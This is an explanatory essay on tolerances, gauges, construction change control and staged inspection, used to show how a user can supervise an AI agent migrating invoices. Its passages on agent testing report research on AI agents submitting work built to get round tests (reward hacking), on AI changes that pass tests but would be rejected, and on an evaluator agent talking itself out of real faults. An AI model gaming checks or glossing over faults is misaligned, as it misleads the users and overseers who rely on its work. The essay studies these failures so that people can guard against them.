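A designer chooses limits by working back from how the parts have to fit together. Suppose a shaft may measure from 19.98 to 20.02 mm across, and the hole it turns in may measure from 20.03 to 20.07 mm. The tightest fit is the largest shaft in the smallest hole, which leaves a gap of 20.03 − 20.02 = 0.01 mm. The loosest is the smallest shaft in the largest hole, which leaves a gap of 20.07 − 19.98 = 0.09 mm. Even the tightest fit leaves a gap, so any shaft within its limits will go into any hole within its limits without filing.

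The gap can vary by 0.08 mm, the sum of the two 0.04 mm tolerances. If the machine rattles with a gap above 0.05 mm, the designer has only 0.04 mm to divide between the parts. The shaft could then measure 20.00 to 20.02 mm and the hole 20.03 to 20.05 mm. Tighter limits usually cost more, because workers have to take more care and inspectors reject more parts, so there is no sense in making them tighter than the machine needs.

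With many parts, the worst case becomes very unlikely. If 100 washers are each within 0.02 mm of their intended thickness, a stack of them could be out by 2 mm only if every washer had the maximum error in the same direction. If n errors are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between −t and +t, the worst total is nt, but the standard deviation of the total is only t√(n/3). For the washers that is about 0.12 mm, so the stack will nearly always be within 0.35 mm of its intended height. This doesn't hold if one badly set machine made all the washers slightly too thick.

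### Taylor's principle

An inspector can check the original hole, with limits of 20.03 and 20.07 mm, using two plugs. The "go" plug matches the lower limit and must slide in, while the "no-go" plug matches the upper limit and must not. Baudin points out that a gauge gives at most one bit of information, a yes or a no, but is quick enough to use on every part. Factories still use such gauges, and BSI, the British standards body, has a 2026 edition of the standard for them.

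Measuring a part one place at a time can miss faults in its shape. William Taylor, an English engineer, patented a way to address this on 30 September 1905. According to Théron (1996), the patent was for checking screws, and engineers later extended the idea to other fits. Under Taylor's principle, the go gauge tests the whole form at once, and the no-go gauge tests each dimension separately.

Suppose the hole is 20.05 mm wide along its whole length, but its centre line bows by 0.06 mm. A short go plug can follow the bend and pass through, but a long, straight shaft can't if it is more than 20.05 − 0.06 = 19.99 mm across. The go plug therefore has to be as long as the hole. *IS:3455-1971* (1971), an Indian standard, says that the hole should "completely assemble" with this plug.

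The no-go gauge needs the opposite design. Suppose a hole is oval, 20.04 mm across one way and 20.10 mm the other, and 20.10 mm is too wide. A round 20.07 mm no-go plug won't enter because the narrow direction stops it, so the inspector will accept the hole. A thin bar 20.07 mm long touches only two points at a time, so it goes in when turned to the wide direction and reveals the fault.

A part works only if everything about it is right together, so it needs a check of the whole. It also needs a separate check of each dimension, because a single bad dimension can spoil the part, and a good dimension can hide a bad one in a combined check. Invoices need separate checks for the same reason. If the agent loses one $80 invoice and enters another $80 invoice twice, the number of invoices and the total owed are both still correct. The user would find the mistake by looking separately for missing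 invoice numbers and for repeated ones. To find out whether the new program works, though, the user should take a customer through the whole process, from the old record to a printed statement.

### Work that passes and shouldn't

Much like a gauge, an acceptance test for software is a check fixed in advance that the work must pass. Typically, the test runs the program on some input, compares the output with the right answer, and reports a pass or a fail. It can err by passing bad work or failing good work.

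Manufacturers have long had to check measurable substitutes for qualities they can't test directly. A baker can't eat every cake to find out whether it is good, so the bakery checks weight, width and sugar content. Baudin also gives the example of the car industry, which checks tens of thousands of specifications per car. In 2022 Buick, the best brand in a survey of new cars, still averaged 1.39 reported problems per car in the first 90 days. If problems occur at random, only about 25 per cent of buyers (e^(−1.39)) had none.

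In March 2026 METR measured how much unacceptable work passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The agent receives a description of a problem and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a change. An automatic grader then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen.

METR asked four people who maintain three of the projects to review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests. For comparison, they also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. METR didn't tell them which changes were AI-written.

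The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure. For example, a model with 34 per cent of its changes accepted would score 50. On this adjusted scale, the models scored an average of 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after allowing for inconsistent reviewing.

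Some of the rejected changes were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke another part of the program or didn't properly fix the problem, the kinds of faults the tests were meant to detect.

The study has several limits. All the changes came from one harness and were small, since the human versions averaged about 17 lines. The maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks. At METR's request, they also overlooked missing tests, which favoured the models. But each model had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and try again, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Current models may well produce less bad work, but that wouldn't make the tests better at catching what remains.

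The human baseline also shows why Gribeauval distrusted an experienced eye. The maintainers refused about a third of the changes that their own projects had accepted. Most of the refused changes probably fell just short, since the maintainers rated the human changes, on average, about 90 per cent of the way to acceptable.

### Tests that refuse good work

Baudin assumes that a product that fails any one check is certain to disappoint its user. This may be fair for car parts, but it is clearly wrong for many software tests.

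OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the benchmark METR used. OpenAI picked 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of the problems.

In 35.5 per cent of the problems, the tests were too strict about how the programmer solved the problem. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct fix that didn't use it would fail. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests covered work that nobody had requested. One description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

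OpenAI chose problems that were difficult for a model, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably much lower. The faulty problems it found make up about 16 per cent of the 500. METR's maintainers looked at 31 AI-written changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected valid work. The two findings are compatible, because METR's sample was small and a change that fails a faulty test may also be wrong.

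As agents improve, a larger share of the work that fails a test will be good work wrongly rejected. Suppose a test rejects 5 per cent of good work and 80 per cent of bad work. If an agent gets 500 jobs in 1,000 right, the test rejects 25 good jobs and 400 bad ones, so about 6 per cent of the rejections are mistakes. If the agent gets 960 right, the test rejects 48 good jobs and 32 bad ones, so 60 per cent of the rejections are mistakes. When a very good agent's work fails, its user should therefore check the test as well as the work.

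A model may pass an unfair test because its training data included the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one case, the tests required a setting that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning included information about that setting from a later version of the software.

OpenAI advised developers to move to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice after auditing the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Human reviewers most often judged that the tests for 9.4 per cent of the tasks checked too little, so incomplete work could pass.

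OpenAI attributes many of these faults to where the tests came from. Programmers wrote them to check one particular change, often after long discussions with colleagues, and weren't trying to define what every acceptable change must do. A user who turns the first correct result into a test can make the same mistake.

### Work shaped to the gauge

Gauges and tests also influence the people and agents who must pass them. Reward hacking means passing a test or scoring well without doing what the test was meant to measure, as the boat did when it collected points without finishing its race.

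In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 long jobs, such as rebuilding an existing program in another language. They estimated that each job would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. Each of 13 combinations of model and harness tried every job five times, for 1,300 runs in all. An average run used 27 million tokens, and no combination succeeded in more than 30 per cent of its runs.

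The researchers searched the records for reward hacking with the help of an AI judge and found at least one attempt in 13.8 per cent of runs. In 132 runs (10.2 per cent), the agent submitted work that contained a clear way around the tests, but none of these earned a pass.

GPT-5.5 submitted such work in 26 per cent of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5 per cent. The companies have since released newer models, so the ranking may have changed, but a user evidently can't assume that one agent will behave like another.

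The record of 132 caught out of 132 may omit some attempts, because Desai and colleagues could count only those that left a trace or set off an alarm. If an agent had quietly fitted its work to the visible tests, they could have counted the run as an honest success. They therefore treat their rates as lower bounds.

The defences also took far more work than most users could manage. Before accepting a job into the benchmark, the researchers used a separate agent to look for ways to cheat. They also restricted what the agents could do during a run, and on some jobs had another agent examine the finished program.

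Desai and colleagues looked more closely at 526 failed runs and classed only 15 per cent as reward hacking. They attributed 73 per cent to code that didn't work or time running out. In all but two runs, they found signs that the agent had checked its own work poorly and that better checking might have exposed the fault. Agents therefore need tests they can run themselves, which makes it harder to decide how many tests to hide.

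### Should the agent see the tests?

Hidden tests can reveal work that passes only the visible ones. Desai and colleagues cite another benchmark, SpecBench, which compares agents' results on visible and hidden tests. The gap between the two results widens as the program gets larger, which suggests that hidden tests are most useful on large jobs.

But hiding tests can be unfair. SWE-bench Verified hides all of its tests, so an agent can't learn that it needs a function called "get_annotation". Hidden tests also deprive the agent of feedback. Desai and colleagues found that if they hid every test, they might have to write over-specific instructions to compensate. For most jobs, they therefore gave the agent some tests it could run without limit and kept stricter ones for the final score.

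Hall's gauges suggest a way to keep this fair. His inspectors had their own set, but it checked the same dimensions as the workers' set, so a worker knew every requirement in advance. By contrast, a box of Robbins & Lawrence gauges from about 1849 has 83 holes and 89 slots, all unlabelled. Alexander wonders whether the makers left off the labels so that only trained inspectors could use the gauges. If so, a worker whose part failed might not have known what to correct.

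By analogy, a user should tell the agent every requirement and hide only some of the cases used to check the work. For example, the user can tell the agent to convert lire correctly without saying which lire invoices they will check. If the user reports each failure and lets the agent try again, the agent can soon fit its work to the hidden cases too, and the user needs new ones.

### Three tests for the invoices

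For the invoice job, the user might write these acceptance tests:

1. Every customer's balance in the new program equals the balance in the old one, to the cent.
2. The euro totals of the old-currency invoices add up to the official conversion of their combined value.
3. The agent's version of each of the 40 sample invoices matches the user's in every field.

The balance test would catch the merged accounts of the father and the son. But a balance includes only what a customer still owes. If 228,000 of the 240,000 invoices are paid, the agent could lose all 228,000 without changing any balance, and the company might not notice until its auditors asked to see one. The user should also add a comparison of each invoice's number, customer, date, amount and status. Each of these five checks is a no-go gauge for one dimension, and a program can run them all in a small part of the user's one day.

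Correct work will almost always fail the total test. Suppose there are 10,000 invoices in marks and lire. Rounding can put each one out by up to half a cent, so their sum could differ from the official figure by as much as €50. By the washer formula, the standard deviation of that difference is 0.5 × √(10,000/3), or about 29 cents. A correct conversion would therefore match the official figure to the cent only about one time in 70.

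Allowing the full €50 would be too generous, because the test would still pass if a €40 invoice were missing. With a tolerance of €1, the test would catch the missing invoice, and correct work would fail only about once in 2,000 times. It would also catch a program that always drops fractions of a cent, since the total would be about €50 short. It would miss an agent swapping the amounts on two invoices, because the total wouldn't change, but the half-cent limit on each invoice would catch that error.

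The sample test is the easiest to pass without doing the job properly, because the agent has had the 40 answers since the first day. Its program could fit those 40 and go wrong elsewhere, even if the agent didn't intend to cheat. The user could convert another ten invoices, which would take 50 minutes, and keep them where the agent can't read them. Each oddity should appear in the visible samples, with a different example among the hidden ones. If the only lire invoice were hidden, the agent would have no warning that its lire amounts were a hundred times too small, and the user would find out only on the last day. Ten invoices are still far too few to catch a rare fault.

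The user should also keep the tests and a copy of the old database where the agent can't change them, much as Hall needed a master set to settle disputes between gauges.

Someone also has to test the tests. Desai and colleagues required that a correct solution pass their tests and that an agent that did nothing fail them. The user can do the same with the 40 converted samples, which should pass, and with copies that each contain one deliberate mistake, which should fail. An empty database should also fail, and this is worth testing because a program that looks up each invoice from the new database in the old one will find no errors if the new database is empty. The program should instead look up each invoice from the old database in the new one, then check separately for invoices that appear only in the new one.

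## Answering questions and controlling changes

A builder digging foundations may find an old cellar that isn't on any drawing, or notice that two drawings put a pipe and a beam in the same place. A medieval mason could walk across the site and ask the master. When the designer is miles away, the builder needs a formal way to raise the problem. Modern construction contracts provide the request for information, the submittal and the change order.

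### Three routes back to the designer

| | Request for information | Submittal | Change order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Asks about a gap or conflict in the documents | Shows in detail how the builder means to do one part of the work | Alters the agreed work, price or finishing date |
| Who starts it | Usually the builder | The builder, often with a subcontractor's drawings | The owner, designer or builder |
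| Who must answer | The architect, or the engineer whose drawing it concerns | The architect, with the engineer for structural parts | The owner and builder must both agree, and the architect usually signs too |
| What goes on record | The numbered question, the answer and the dates | The drawing or sample, with the reviewer's stamp and comments | The change and its effect on price and time |
| Work meanwhile | The builder works elsewhere or goes ahead at his own risk | That part waits for approval | The old contract stands until they sign, though owners can often order urgent work and settle the price later |

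The answer to a request for information is supposed to explain the contract without changing it. If the answer adds work, the builder asks for a change order, so a question about a missing dimension can lead to a dispute about money.

Submittals exist because no architect can design every detail, and a steel fabricator may know more about joining steel than the architect does. Taylor (1996), in *Liability of Design Professionals for the Review/Approval of Contractor Submittals*, distinguishes four kinds: shop drawings (from which a workshop makes the parts), product samples, proposed substitutes under an "or equal" clause, and methods that need approval. IRMI's *Design Professional Review of Submittals under the AIA Documents* explains that under the American Institute of Architects' standard contract, the architect checks a submittal only against the contract documents and the design concept.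 The builder remains responsible for dimensions, quantities and methods. Approval doesn't make a submittal part of the contract, so a builder who wants to depart from the contract drawings must point out the departure and get separate agreement to it.

### What changes cost on California's highways

A change to a road contract has an obvious cost in asphalt and labour. It also disrupts the order of work and makes the two sides haggle and sometimes go to court. Bajari and colleagues call the costs of this disruption and dispute adaptation costs. In the 2014 version of their study of highway paving contracts, they estimate these at 7.5 to 14 per cent of the winning bid.

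Bajari and colleagues inferred these costs from bids. If changes brought contractors pure profit, competition should make them lower their bids by a dollar for every dollar of profit they expected. The 2007 draft found that for certain kinds of change, bids instead rose by about two dollars for each dollar of extra payment. Contractors apparently expected these changes to cost them more than the state would pay, and raised their bids to cover the difference. The estimate therefore depends on contractors forecasting changes well, which experienced pavers probably do.

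A contractor can also profit by keeping quiet about a mistake in the state's estimates. Suppose the state expects a job to need 25,000 tons of asphalt and 10,000 square yards of sidewalk, and a contractor would normally charge $25 a ton and $9 a square yard. If he thinks the true quantities are 30,000 and 7,000, he can bid $26.60 and $5 instead. His total bid is the same, so he is just as likely to win, but if he is right about the quantities, he is paid $20,000 more. Bajari and colleagues found that this practice added much less to bids than adaptation costs did.

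Boston's "Big Dig" road project is an extreme case. Its 12,000 changes contributed to $1.6 billion in cost overruns, $737 million of which the Boston Globe traced to incomplete designs.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On the evening of 17 July 1981, two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the roughly year-old Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri. According to the National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982), the collapse killed 113 people and injured 186. Later accounts give 114 deaths.

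Three walkways crossed the lobby, all hung from the roof on steel rods. The fourth-floor walkway was directly above the second-floor one, while the third-floor walkway hung separately to one side and did not fall. Each walkway rested on hollow steel beams. The rods passed through holes near the ends of these beams, with a nut and washer beneath each hole to hold the beam up.

In the engineer's drawings, six long rods ran from the roof through the fourth-floor beams and down to the second-floor beams. According to *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse*, the steel fabricator changed the design to two sets of shorter rods during January and February 1979 to simplify assembly. One set ran from the roof to the fourth-floor beams. The other hung from those beams, four inches further in, and held up the second-floor beams.

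The effect of this change is easy to calculate. Let W be the load that each walkway puts on one rod. With the walkways carrying the weight of people that the building code assumed, W was about 20.3 kips (1 kip is 1,000 pounds of force).

- **One long rod.** The nut under the fourth-floor beam holds up only the fourth-floor walkway, so the force on it is W. The second-floor walkway pulls on the rod further down and puts no load on that nut.
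- **Two short rods.** The lower rod now pulls the fourth-floor beam down with a force W, in addition to the fourth-floor walkway's own W. For the beam to stay still, the nut under it must push up with W + W = 2W, or about 40.7 kips.

Two people can hang from one rope if each can hold their own weight. If the lower person lets go of the rope and grabs the upper person's ankles, the rope carries the same load, but the upper person's hands have to hold twice as much.

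The change put extra load on the connection between beam and rod, but not on the rods themselves, which carry W below the fourth floor and 2W above it in both arrangements. Someone who checked only whether the rods were thick enough would therefore have got the same answer before and after. The upper rods were too thin to meet the code in either arrangement, but they didn't break.

That connection was already too weak. The National Bureau of Standards built copies of it and tested them to destruction. Under the code's safety factor, a connection should have held at least 1.67 times its design load before it failed.

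| Fourth-floor connection | As designed | As built |
|---|---|---|
| Design load | 20.3 kips | 40.7 kips |
| Strength expected under the code | 33.9 kips | 68 kips |
| Estimated actual strength | 20.5 kips | 18.6 kips |
| Share of expected strength | 60% | 27% |

On the night of the collapse, the most heavily loaded connection carried about 21.4 kips, of which people accounted for only 2.5 kips. The walkways had barely been able to support their own weight since they were built. With the original rod design, the connections would still have violated the building code, but they would have held that night's crowd.

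#### How the change got through

At the structural engineering firm, one engineer, Daniel Duncan, was in daily charge of the hotel project, and another, Jack Gillum, was legally responsible for the design. According to *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* (Rechtien, 2014), which draws on the later court judgment, Duncan approved the fabricator's proposal and vouched for it without doing the checks he later admitted were necessary. Neither engineer reviewed the fabricator's shop drawings. A technician checked sizes and materials, although the firm's policy required a detailed check of any connection whose failure could bring down the structure. The contractor, engineer and architect all stamped the drawings as reviewed.

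Even before the change, it was unclear who was responsible for designing the connections. Duncan testified that he had meant the fabricator to design them, but his drawings didn't give the loads the fabricator needed. The fabricator assumed that the engineer had already designed the connections on the drawings, so nobody designed them. A request for information asking who was designing the connections, and for what loads, might have exposed the problem before anyone thought of changing the rods.

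The National Bureau of Standards asked for the original design calculations and any change orders for the walkways but could not obtain them. Some may have existed, but a change that doubled the load on a critical part should have left both calculations and a change order. The shop drawings showed the new arrangement but gave no reason to think it was safe.

Comparing the finished work with the drawings wouldn't have helped, because the builders had followed the shop drawings, and neither bad materials nor bad workmanship played a significant part in the collapse. The architect's log for 30 October 1979 may contain one more warning. It records a report that fitters were refusing to work on one of the walkways because of a comment by inspectors looking at the lobby's connections.

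Missouri's licensing board began proceedings against Duncan, Gillum and their firm in 1984. After a 27-day hearing, a commission found all three grossly negligent, and they lost their licences. The engineers argued on appeal that custom allowed them to leave the connections to the fabricator, but the court held that custom couldn't override the law on who was responsible. Engineers avoided the word "approved" on their stamps, apparently on their insurers' advice, but the original judge ruled that a "review" stamp also meant approval, according to Zweig Group's *Shop drawing liability*.

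A better rule is to require the calculation along with the change. Under MoDOT's *106.16 Special Designs and Shop Drawings*, a manufacturer who alters one of the Missouri highway department's standard concrete designs must send drawings and design data that bear an engineer's seal, and the department keeps the files. A reviewer can still fail to read the data, but can easily notice if it is missing.

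### When agents ask and when they guess

An AI agent can ask the user questions if its harness gives it a tool for doing so. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that, in ordinary use, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it.

In 35 per cent of the cases where Claude stopped, it did so to offer a choice between approaches, and in 13 per cent to clarify a vague or incomplete request. When people interrupted, their most common reason (32 per cent) was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In many of those cases, the agent had presumably carried on without something its user knew, and the user was there to notice, which would not be so for an agent working overnight. The typical stretch of work in this study lasted about 45 seconds, so the figures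 may not apply to runs of several days. Anthropic also warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

Researchers can test whether agents ask when they need to by removing something essential from the instructions. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *LHAW* to produce 285 incomplete tasks, then ran agents on them with and without a tool for asking a simulated user. On 100 tasks that used various software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 had solved every complete version at least once in three tries. It solved 47 per cent of the incomplete versions when it could not ask and 78 per cent when it could.

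Some models asked questions much more often than others. On 100 incomplete programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81 per cent of its attempts, and its success rate rose from 69 to 91 per cent when it had a tool for asking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11 per cent of its attempts and solved 79 per cent of the tasks with or without the tool. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers deliberately included many tasks that agents failed without the missing information, so these figures don't show how often agents fail because ordinary instructions are incomplete.

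Pu and colleagues also found that vague wording could be worse than leaving a detail out. A phrase like "an appropriate color" often led agents to make a confident wrong assumption, whereas without it they might notice that something was missing. The instruction "Handle old currencies sensibly" is vague in the same way.

The timing of an answer also matters. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, took 84 of these incomplete tasks and supplied the missing information at fixed points, whether or not the agent had asked. On tool-use tasks whose instructions left out the goal, agents succeeded 78 per cent of the time if they learned it a tenth of the way through, 50 per cent at three-tenths and 39 per cent at seven-tenths. The 39 per cent rate was about the same as when they never learned the goal.

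Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs, such as which file to use, stays useful until about halfway through a task, but the evidence is thin. Agents that got the information at the halfway point succeeded 36 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for agents that never got it, a difference of about one success across 28 combinations of task and model. On programming tasks, learning the goal nine-tenths of the way through still raised success from 46 to 71 per cent. Early answers are generally better, but these results don't support a single deadline for every job.

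The agents tended to ask questions late when left to decide for themselves on simulated office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of 100 sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash again never asked. All three models are from 2025, and newer ones may ask more or at better moments.

### Interruptions and silent assumptions

Questions take up the user's time, and an agent can be told to ask fewer. In one set of 300 runs, Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that its user was sitting beside it waiting to answer, and in another they told it that the user was a busy executive. It asked 266 questions in the first set and 124 in the second. Being able to ask improved its average score for partial progress by 25.6 points with the attentive user, but only 16.7 with the executive.

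The 142 questions it didn't ask therefore cost about 9 points in each of 300 runs, which adds up to the progress of about 27 complete tasks. That is roughly one task lost for every five questions avoided. If a question costs the user five minutes, including the time to get back to other work, the user would spend 25 minutes to save a task. This is a bad bargain for a ten-minute errand and a very good one for a three-day job. (It is only a rough calculation, because Pu and colleagues didn't measure the cost of people's time.)

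If the agent stops at two in the morning and the user answers at nine, it loses seven hours. It can reduce that loss by setting aside the doubtful invoices and converting the others, just as a builder with an unanswered question works on another part of the building. The rule for settling a point in advance still applies, except that an unasked question causes more rework with every invoice converted on the wrong assumption.

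When the agent makes an assumption, it should record what it assumed. The user then doesn't have to respond overnight and can find and reverse the assumption the next day. If the agent doesn't record it, the user first has to discover that there was a choice.

Too many requests can also make approval meaningless. A user who finds forty approval requests from the night before may well approve them without reading them. Anthropic found that people new to Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users were still supervising it, since they also interrupted it more often.

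Grouping questions helps when they all need the same kind of decision. The user has already asked for one list of possible duplicate customers. If it has 300 pairs, the user can finish it in 50 minutes at ten seconds a pair, whereas 300 separate messages would disrupt several days. Putting several unrelated questions into one message is less helpful. Pu and colleagues used an AI judge to look for faults in the agents' questions, and this was the most common fault it found.

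### A planner, a generator and an evaluator

A second agent can also save the user time by reviewing the first one's proposals. An engineer at Anthropic tried this in 2026 with three agents that built complete applications from short requests.

The planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a full description of the product. The engineer told it to leave out detailed technical decisions, because a mistake in those would spread into everything built on them. It seemed better to specify what the agents had to deliver and let them work out how.

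The generator wrote the program in stages, called sprints, with one feature in each. The plan was too general to test against, so the generator and the evaluator first had to agree on what "done" would mean for each sprint. The generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, the evaluator reviewed the proposal, and they exchanged files until they agreed. The generator wrote code only after that, much as a builder gets a submittal approved before starting the work it covers.

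After each stage, the evaluator tested the running program by clicking through it in a browser. It graded the work on four criteria, including whether the features worked. If any grade fell below its threshold, the stage failed and the generator received a list of faults.

The first request was one sentence asking for a program for making simple video games. The planner expanded it into 16 features over ten sprints. The third sprint, which covered the editor for game levels, had 27 criteria. For comparison, the engineer gave the same sentence to a single agent. Its program looked reasonable at first, but the game didn't work because the characters on the screen didn't respond to the controls. The three agents produced a game the engineer could play, though one level had a wall too high to jump over. Running them cost over 20 times as much as running the single agent.

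The evaluator was a poor inspector in early runs. It found real problems, then reasoned that they weren't serious and approved the work. It also tested superficially. The engineer read its logs, looked for judgments that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. Its grading became reasonable after several rounds of this, but it still missed some bugs in less obvious features.

These builds used Claude Opus 4.5. When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed parts of the system one at a time to see which still mattered. The sprints were unnecessary, so the engineer dropped them and the agreements before each one. The evaluator then checked the work at the end instead of after every stage. The planner was still useful, because without it the generator built a less ambitious program.

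With this simpler system, the agents took about four hours and $124 to build a program for composing and recording music. The evaluator still caught important omissions, including a record button that didn't record anything. The engineer concluded that an evaluator is worth paying for only on tasks the model can't do reliably alone, and that those tasks change as models improve.

This was one engineer's report on a few builds, judged by the person who had designed the system. Nobody gave a single agent the same budget, so the comparison can't separate the value of the agreements from the value of spending 20 times as much. Two agents can also agree on 27 criteria and still share a mistake, such as merging the father's account with the son's.

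### Three messages about the invoices

On the first morning, the agent in the invoice example searches the old database for repeated invoice numbers and finds some. The mapping tells it to copy every number unchanged, but the new program accepts each number only once. The documents conflict, and the auditors may care about the answer, so the agent should ask:

> The old program restarted its numbering in 2004, so 1,200 invoice numbers each belong to two invoices. The new program won't accept a number twice. May I add the year to the later invoice's number in each pair, so that the second 10452 becomes 10452-2004? Until you answer, I will leave out these 2,400 invoices and convert the rest.

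The user can answer this in one word or call the auditors first, and 99 per cent of the invoices don't have to wait for the answer.

Other gaps aren't worth an interruption. Suppose a few descriptions are too long for the new program. The agent can choose a harmless solution and log it:

> Assumption 7: 85 invoices have descriptions longer than the 200 characters the new program allows. I put the rest of each description in the notes field. I listed these invoices in a separate file and left the old text unchanged in case you want something else.

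This loses no information, and the user can check it by opening any invoice on the list.

The third message concerns payments. The old program records which payment settled which invoice, and loading all these links is slow. The agent could save time by entering one combined payment for each customer. It may propose this change but must not make it alone:

> I propose replacing the separate payments with one combined payment per customer. Customers' balances will stay the same, but the new program will determine which invoices the money settles. I've tried this on a copy with a disputed invoice and a part-paid one, and I've attached the results. I won't load any payments until you approve or refuse.

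The trial matters because the change would look safe to someone who checked only the balances. Suppose a customer disputes a $500 invoice from January and has paid an $800 invoice from February, leaving a balance of $500. If the new program applies the $800 to the oldest invoice first, it will settle the disputed invoice and leave $500 owing on February's. The balance is the same, just as the forces in the hotel's rods stayed the same, but the customer will get a reminder for the February invoice, which they have already paid.

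The user should refuse this change, and the harness should treat no reply as a refusal. The agent can then spend the third day loading the payments one by one.

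## Inspecting the work before it is covered up

An agent asks a question only when it notices something worth asking about. The user has to find everything else by inspecting the work, and sometimes there is only a short time to do so. In a building, concrete covers the steel bars and plaster covers the pipes, so a client who visits only on the last day can't check them without breaking up the later work. Clients therefore learned to inspect in stages, and some were doing so more than two thousand years ago.

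### Red pigment at Lebadeia

Late in the third century BC, a league of Greek cities was building a temple of Zeus at Lebadeia and displayed its building contracts on stone slabs nearby. One contract covers 13 blocks for the floor outside the temple's inner chamber. Each block had to fit tightly against its neighbours, and once the mason had set it, nobody could see its sides or underside.

According to the translation in Attalus' *Contract for Work in the Temple of Zeus at Lebadeia*, the contractor had to test these faces with red pigment and pure olive oil. In this kind of test, a mason coats a straight-edge with the pigment and lays it on the stone, which leaves colour on the high spots. He cuts those down and repeats the test until the colour spreads evenly. At Lebadeia, the sides had to make solid contact for at least nine fingers, or about 17 centimetres, around three edges.

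The contract also required the contractor to show the setting of the blocks to the architect, the joints to the architect's deputy, and the metal clamps and the lead poured around them to the temple commissioners. The rule was "let him close tight nothing unexhibited". If he broke it, he had to take the block up, redo the work from the beginning and pay a fine. The commissioners kept a standard in the sanctuary for checking his rubbing stones, much as Hall kept a master set of gauges. Under a companion contract for carving the inscriptions, they also held back a tenth of each payment until they had approved all the work.

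The temple was never finished. Gelder, in *Professional Roles in Greek Construction Contracts*, compares 36 such contracts and suggests that war or "an obsession with close supervision" may have stopped the work. Good contractors might have refused to bid on these terms, or the inspections might have caused delays and then disputes about the delays. This is a reasonable guess. The contract gave the contractor extra time if the commissioners supplied stones late, but the surviving text gives none if the architect was late to inspect them.

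### Clerks of works, resident engineers and hold points

The architect at Lebadeia could inspect a joint in person, but an absent designer needs somebody else to do it. On a building, this person has often been a clerk of works, whom the client pays to stay on site and report to the architect. On a bridge or a dam, a resident engineer does a similar job as deputy to a consulting engineer, whose office may be in another city.

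| | What they see | What they can stop | What they record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk of works | Materials as they arrive, and each day's workmanship | Usually nothing alone. Under common British contracts, the architect must confirm a clerk's direction within two working days | A site diary and regular reports to the architect |
| Resident engineer | The same, and measurements of how the structure is behaving | Whatever the consulting engineer has delegated, which often includes rejecting bad work | Diaries, survey readings and test results |
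| Inspector at a hold point | One stage of the work, such as the steel bars before the concrete goes in | The next stage, until the inspector releases it | A signed release, with the date and what the inspector checked |

At a hold point, the builder has to wait for the inspector. Many inspection plans also have less strict "witness points", where the builder tells the inspector when a stage will be ready and may carry on if nobody comes.

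Contracts often also let the engineer order the builder to uncover finished work. Typically, the builder pays if the work is bad and the client pays if it is sound. An engineer who only suspects a fault may therefore hesitate to give the order, whereas inspecting the same work before it was covered would have cost almost nothing.

Hold points work best when one stage covers another all at once, as when a concrete pour buries a whole floor of steel bars. Bricklayers cover the inside of a wall gradually, and it would be impractical to stop them for inspection after every row. An inspector has to be present during that kind of work.

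### The Quebec Bridge

On 29 August 1907, the southern side of a half-built bridge over the St Lawrence River near Quebec fell into the water. The bridge would have had the longest span of its type in the world. According to *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907*, 75 workers died and only 11 of those on the span survived.

Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge collapse* points out that Theodore Cooper, the engineer responsible for approving the design and inspecting the work, was in New York, more than 800 kilometres from the bridge. Four days after the collapse, Cooper wrote that he "could not stand the physical test" of being at the site, in a letter now among the exhibits of the Royal Commission that investigated the collapse.

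The Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) found that the bridge fell because the lower chords near the main pier gave way. These were the large steel members along the bottom of the structure, which the bridge's weight compressed lengthways. The designing engineer at the Phoenix Bridge Company, the builder, had designed them badly, and Cooper had approved the design. The steel was good and the workshop had made the parts well.

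The Commission also found a mistake that had been hidden under later work for years. A very large bridge must support its own weight, which its designers don't know until they have sized its parts. They therefore start with a guess, calculate the forces, choose the size of each part and add up what the parts weigh. If the total is more than the guess, they repeat the calculation with the new figure until the two agree. At Quebec the guess was too low, and nobody repeated the calculation.

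By early 1905, the drawings for the arm between the shore and the main pier were almost complete, so the designers could have calculated its weight accurately. Only a small part of the steel had gone through the workshop, and none had been erected. The Commission blamed their failure to do so partly on pressure of work in the design office and partly on the designer's confidence in his own figures, which Cooper shared.

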